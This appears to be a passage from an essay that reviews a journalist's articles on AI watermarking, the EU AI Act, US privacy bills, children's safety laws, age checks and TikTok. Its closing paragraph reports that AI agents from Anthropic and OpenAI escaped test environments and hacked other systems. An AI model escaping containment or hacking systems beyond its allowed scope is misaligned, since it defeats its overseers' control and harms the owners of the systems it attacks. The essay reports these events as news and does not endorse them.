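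A victim who sues must still show which product made the fake. Farid could not be sure that the Baltimore clip was synthetic, let alone name the software. A watermark tied to one company would supply that evidence, so his proposal depends partly on the labeling that he and Kerschbaum found difficult.

### Europe's marking duty

Leffer wrote in August 2023 that "recently passed" European rules required companies to try to distinguish AI output from human work. If she meant the AI Act, she was early, since it entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties on AI-generated content began two years later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave companies four more months to comply for systems already on the market.

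| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of new generative AI systems | Mark output in machine-readable form |
| August 2, 2026 | Deployers (organizations and professionals using AI) | Visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest |
| December 2, 2026 | Providers of systems on the market before August 2 | Mark output in machine-readable form |

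A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The law deals with Ho's mismatch by limiting the duty to what technology can do. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "so far as this is technically feasible" (DLA Piper, 2026), and providers may take cost into account. A company can therefore comply fully while some of its output goes undetected.

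The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out the details. Because no single technique satisfies all four criteria, the code generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if the passage is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission reports that 266 organizations had signed the code by November 18, 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

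In the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's order, the comparable duty comes from state law. California's act took effect on the same day as the European rules, and CREATe, a copyright research center, calls it "very similar". The California act covers images, audio and video but not text.

### What has changed since 2023

Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do, a language model normally uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The method doesn't favor a fixed half of the vocabulary, but anyone with the key can check whether Claude's word choices fit it. Google tested the technique on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. SynthID now covers text,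 photos, audio and video, according to industry coverage cited by United Nations University. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still marking mainly images and audio in August.

Some critics say any watermark must worsen the writing because it interferes with word choice. This objection is stronger against the favored-half method, which changes the odds of each word, than against Anthropic's. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

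Secrecy is less of a problem than Leffer suggested. She wrote that a watermark's exact nature must stay hidden from users, but Google published its method in *Nature*, and only the key has to be secret. Kerschbaum's dilemma over access to the detector remains. Anthropic lets anyone check a file for its signed label but offers text detection only to approved organizations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

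His hope for a shared protocol has come partly true. Each company still has its own key, and Anthropic's cannot identify text from another company's model. But under the code, signatories must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for instance through a common service that sends each query to the right company. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that the code also directs them to preserve metadata they find in files their systems process. These measures help people find marks but do not make the marks harder to remove.

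Watermarks are still vulnerable to editing. Anthropic says that light changes probably won't erase its watermark but a complete rewrite will, and a developer has already released a tool that he says removes it. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter of the National Information Standards Organization objected that a yes-or-no mark cannot show how somebody used AI. Claude's translation of an author's own essay carries the watermark, just as an essay Claude writes from scratch does. A teacher who treats the mark as proof of cheating could accuse a student who only needed help with English.

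Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly when people know that AI made something. This gives publishers who depend on attention a reason to avoid visible labels, and people who want to deceive have an even stronger reason to avoid them.

Farid's doubt about open models has held up best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*, written in 2024, reported that a user could remove the watermark from the image generator Stable Diffusion by disabling a single line of code. Researchers had built watermarks into the weights of open text models, and these survived some editing of the output, but no known technique was sure to survive further training of the model. European law cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Act also leaves out many of the people most likely to misuse them,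 because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who fakes a principal's voice out of spite has no duty under the Act to label the recording, and the recording may carry no watermark if they used an old open model.

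## Congress, Europe and the case for a federal privacy law

Leffer's articles on training data, children's safety, TikTok and age checks share an argument for a federal privacy law. AI developers and social media platforms can do much of their harm because American law barely limits the personal information they collect. Banning one app or checking visitors' ages does not limit that collection. By this argument, Congress should pass a single law limiting what data any company may collect and sell.

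Leffer never sets out the case for a federal privacy law in one place, and most of it comes from people she interviewed. Anne Toomey McKenna, a law professor at the University of Richmond, put it most directly in the TikTok article for Scientific American, saying that without a federal law that limits data collection, "we're never really going to address the problem". Leffer came closest to making the case herself in Bushwick and Leffer's 2023 podcast episode *Generative AI Models Are Sucking Up Data from All Over the Internet*. She said that holding companies accountable for their training data would take "some sort of federal privacy regulation", which the United States did not have. Biden had called for such a law when he announced the 2023 order.

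The bills in these articles dealt with platforms and data rather than AI, and Leffer wrote no article about the AI proposals then before Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had a plan to license developers of the most powerful models and a bill to deny generative AI Section 230 protection. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed transparency and certification rules for high-risk systems. That Congress passed none of these proposals. AI safety bills were again unfinished when members returned after the 2026 midterms, according to PYMNTS's *Lame Duck Congress Faces Deadline on Cybersecurity and AI Safety Bills* (2026).

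### Training data

Developers collect most of their training data with two kinds of program, as Leffer explained in Scientific American. Crawlers follow links from page to page and record the addresses, and scrapers download the pages' contents. They can easily reach anything a visitor can see without logging in. One artist found a photograph from her medical file in LAION, a database of image links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. She had signed a form refusing permission to share the photograph. Taking a page down does not help once someone has copied it, said Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI. Website owners can post a notice asking scrapers to stay away, but they depend on the people running the scrapers to comply voluntarily.

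Jennifer King told Leffer that where people had a right to have their data deleted, AI companies ignored their requests or replied that nobody could prove where the data had come from. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that even a cooperative company had no clear way to make a finished model unlearn something. Each training example slightly changes many of the same weights, so there is no separate record to erase. To be certain the data was gone, the company would have to retrain the model without it, which Dodge said could cost up to tens of millions of dollars.

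Deletion is more feasible than this suggests. A company doesn't need to retrain for every request, because developers replace their models regularly and could leave the deleted material out of the next one. Researchers have also tried splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, a deletion requires retraining only one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation, though the combined system is usually less capable. The obstacle King describes is harder to get around, because a company has to find a person's data before it can leave it out.

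Leffer claimed, without citing a source, that no policy or ruling would make companies rebuild their models. She was right about large generative models, but she left out two relevant cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A year later it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from children's data. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the commission could demand the same of OpenAI. Copyright law has not forced a rebuild either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books, but it kept its models.

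A federal privacy law also probably would not have solved the problem Leffer described. The main bills of 2022 and 2024 both exempted publicly available information, as California's law does. That exemption covers blogs, public profiles and much else that scrapers collect. Such a law might still have protected the artist's medical photograph, because nobody had lawfully made it public, but it would not have protected her old blog posts.

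Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such general exemption, and it made a difference. After regulators raised concerns, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for about a year, then gave users a way to object. Americans had no equivalent right. But King's complaint about ignored requests also applied to Europe, so even a broad privacy law achieves little when regulators do not enforce it.

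### Children's safety

In a September 2023 Scientific American article, Leffer presented privacy law as an alternative to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). That Senate bill would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and depression. The American Psychological Association supported it as a first step toward holding companies accountable. The American Civil Liberties Union feared that state officials would decide what counted as harmful and use that power against LGBTQ+ teenagers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, had just appeared to imply that her state would use the bill to keep information about transgender issues from minors. Her legislative director denied that she meant this.

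Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Leffer that if companies treated people's data with respect, "a whole set of safety risks get mitigated". The reasoning is that a platform uses its record of what a child watches to choose the next video, so with less data it is less able to hold the child's attention with increasingly extreme material.

That is plausible for recommendations but doesn't help much with the other dangers Leffer listed, such as bullies and strangers with bad intentions, who need only a way to send messages. The evidence on harm was also limited. The psychologist Mary Alvord acknowledged that researchers could report correlations between heavy social media use and poor mental health but not cause and effect. Leffer claimed only that privacy legislation "might" improve matters, alongside better design and education.

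The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, along with parental controls that extend to AI chatbots. It has no duty of care, and several senators have called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The two chambers still had not agreed by October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

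Lawmakers have meanwhile added privacy provisions to the children's bills. A June compromise on the KIDS Act added data protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. In September a House subcommittee replaced a proposed ban on social media for children with a rule on consent to data collection, as Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) describes. Livingstone's approach has gained support in Congress, though mostly for minors.

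### Age checks

Age verification is the clearest case of a narrow measure that can make data collection worse. When Leffer interviewed Olivier Blazy for Scientific American in spring 2024, Kansas, Florida and Idaho had just joined five other states in requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Visitors usually prove their age by giving a third-party company an ID card, a face scan or bank details, which someone could connect to their viewing. Blazy compared a database of faces to a piñata for hackers. He had also got past one check with a picture of an ID card he found online.

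Blazy had helped France's data protection authority design a method that separates the two kinds of information:

1. The website sends the visitor's browser a challenge, a piece of data that needs a valid response.
2. The browser takes the challenge to an age-verification provider of the visitor's choice.
3. The provider confirms with a digital signature that the visitor is 18 or older.
4. The browser passes the signature to the website.

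The website learns only whether the visitor is an adult, and the provider learns only that someone has asked for a check. The site can still see the visitor's IP address, as any site can. If the two parties compared records, they might also be able to connect a person to a site by matching the times of their requests.

Blazy's method partly answers the objection that age checks must expose people's data, since a legislature could require a private method. He still opposes age-check laws and called his own work "damage control". Teenagers can avoid the checks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. He acknowledged that checks might keep young children from coming across pornography by accident.

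France now requires pornography sites to offer at least one method of this kind. American states have generally let sites choose among methods. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law 6–3 in June 2025. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the KIDS Act would lead more sites to check ages without explicitly requiring it. According to Roll Call, he reasoned that platforms liable for what happens to teenagers must work out which users are teenagers, and that most will turn to identity documents or age-estimation software.

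### TikTok and the data brokers

Leffer argued against the TikTok bill in Scientific American, writing that China could get Americans' data without the app. She wrote that there was no public proof that its owner, ByteDance, had given American users' data to Beijing, and only limited evidence that it had shared any, in a case involving protesters in Hong Kong. Data brokers, however, sold personal information worldwide. One of the largest held about 3,000 pieces of data on every American consumer, according to a 2020 report from a NATO research center. A Consumer Reports study of about 700 Facebook users found that an average of 2,230 companies had sent data on each of them to Facebook.

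These figures show that a ban would leave most of the trade in place, but it could still be useful. Chinese law can compel a company to cooperate with the state, and an app on someone's phone supplies fresher and more detailed information than a broker's file. A country can reasonably restrict one source of data before it restricts the others. The bill's supporters also feared that Beijing could use TikTok's recommendations to influence what Americans saw, an argument that Leffer barely covered and a danger that a privacy law would not address.

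Leffer called the TikTok bill's fate "highly uncertain", but Congress enacted a version of it in April 2024, within weeks of her article. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the data TikTok collected, and did not require Congress to deal with every other app first. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. The largest new investors were Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. The venture's new privacy policy allowed the app to collect precise location data, depending on the user's settings. The sale changed the app's ownership but, as Leffer's sources had predicted, did not reduce its data collection.

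In an order on February 28, 2024, Biden tried to restrict data brokers' sales to countries including China and Russia. Leffer reported three weaknesses in the order: sellers can struggle to verify where a buyer is, an intermediary can resell the data, and technology companies that sell their own users' data do not count as brokers.

The Justice Department's rule under the order, which took effect in April 2025, addresses two of these criticisms better than Leffer expected. It applies to anyone who sells sensitive data in bulk, including the company that first collected it. American sellers must also make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to the listed countries. Verification remains difficult, and the rule does not cover sales within the United States. A separate law that Congress passed in April 2024 covers only companies selling data they did not collect directly from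 people, so the third criticism still applies to it.

### Why Congress has not acted

Calli Schroeder expected the technology lobby to mount its opposition through media campaigns and withheld donations, but that opposition is only part of the explanation. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, said in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) that some earlier bills had failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption, which would replace state laws with a federal one.

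Some businesses now want a federal law for the same reason. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026 and that small companies were struggling with the differences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). She was speaking in support of the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. Her testimony suggests that a national standard could lower compliance costs, provided that it replaces the state laws. Those costs are the usual objection to privacy law, because they are said to hit small firms hardest.

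The bill differs from its two main predecessors on the points that matter most to Leffer's argument:

| Bill | Limit on collection | Stronger state laws | Lawsuits by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | What a requested service or a listed purpose needs | Mostly replaced | Yes, with limits |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | What a requested service or a listed purpose needs | Mostly replaced | Yes, with limits |
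| SECURE Data Act (2026) | What the company's own disclosed purposes need | Replaced | No |

The SECURE Data Act would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. But a company could name AI training among its purposes and keep collecting whatever it reasonably needed for that. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Schroeder's organization, objected that companies could do as they pleased if they disclosed it in a policy few people read. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all brokers in one step. In Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's consumer protection office similarly objected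 that the state would be unable to respond to new technologies with stronger rules.

Leffer's articles treat a federal privacy law as a clear improvement on having none and do not discuss preemption of state laws. Even the SECURE Data Act would probably be an improvement for people in states without a privacy law, but it could leave Californians with less protection. Congress is unlikely to pass a comprehensive law soon. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy association, told Quinlan in September that the chance of one by the end of 2026 was "vanishingly small". New state privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028.

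### Europe's AI Act

Leffer mentioned the AI Act only in passing. In autumn 2023 she described it as "close to becoming law", which was fair, since negotiators reached a deal that December and Parliament passed the final text in March 2024, as Wired-Gov's *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) records. Member states endorsed it on May 21, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024).

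When Leffer wrote of "recently passed" rules in August 2023, the AI Act was still under negotiation. *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Parliament had approved only its preferred version on June 14, which opened talks with the European Commission and national governments. That version would have required labels on content from models such as GPT, so Leffer probably mistook a negotiating position for a law. She may instead have meant the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lists marking deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce risks. That law, however, did not require every AI company to mark its output.

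Scientific American's longer article on the Act, *Europe's New AI Rules Could Go Global*, is by Chris Stokel-Walker, a freelance journalist. Two of the experts he interviewed in early 2024 doubted that regulators would enforce the Act firmly. Michael Veale of University College London expected private standards bodies to settle the details and companies to certify themselves, and he suspected that "actual enforcement of the regime will be low". Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to the GDPR, whose enforcement had been patchy and slow at first but was improving.

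The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and places duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Its core comes from European product safety law, under which technical standards supply much of the detail. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call the result a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a softer body of standards. They also note that the Act gives individuals no right of redress. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can complain to a regulator and, if dissatisfied, take it to court.

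General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This partly addresses Leffer's complaint about secrecy, but people won't be able to tell from a summary whether their own data was used.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
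| August 2, 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, postponed from August 2027 |

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. This supports Veale's worry about standards, because the standards bodies had not finished their work in time for the original deadline.

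Enforcement may soon face its first real test. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.
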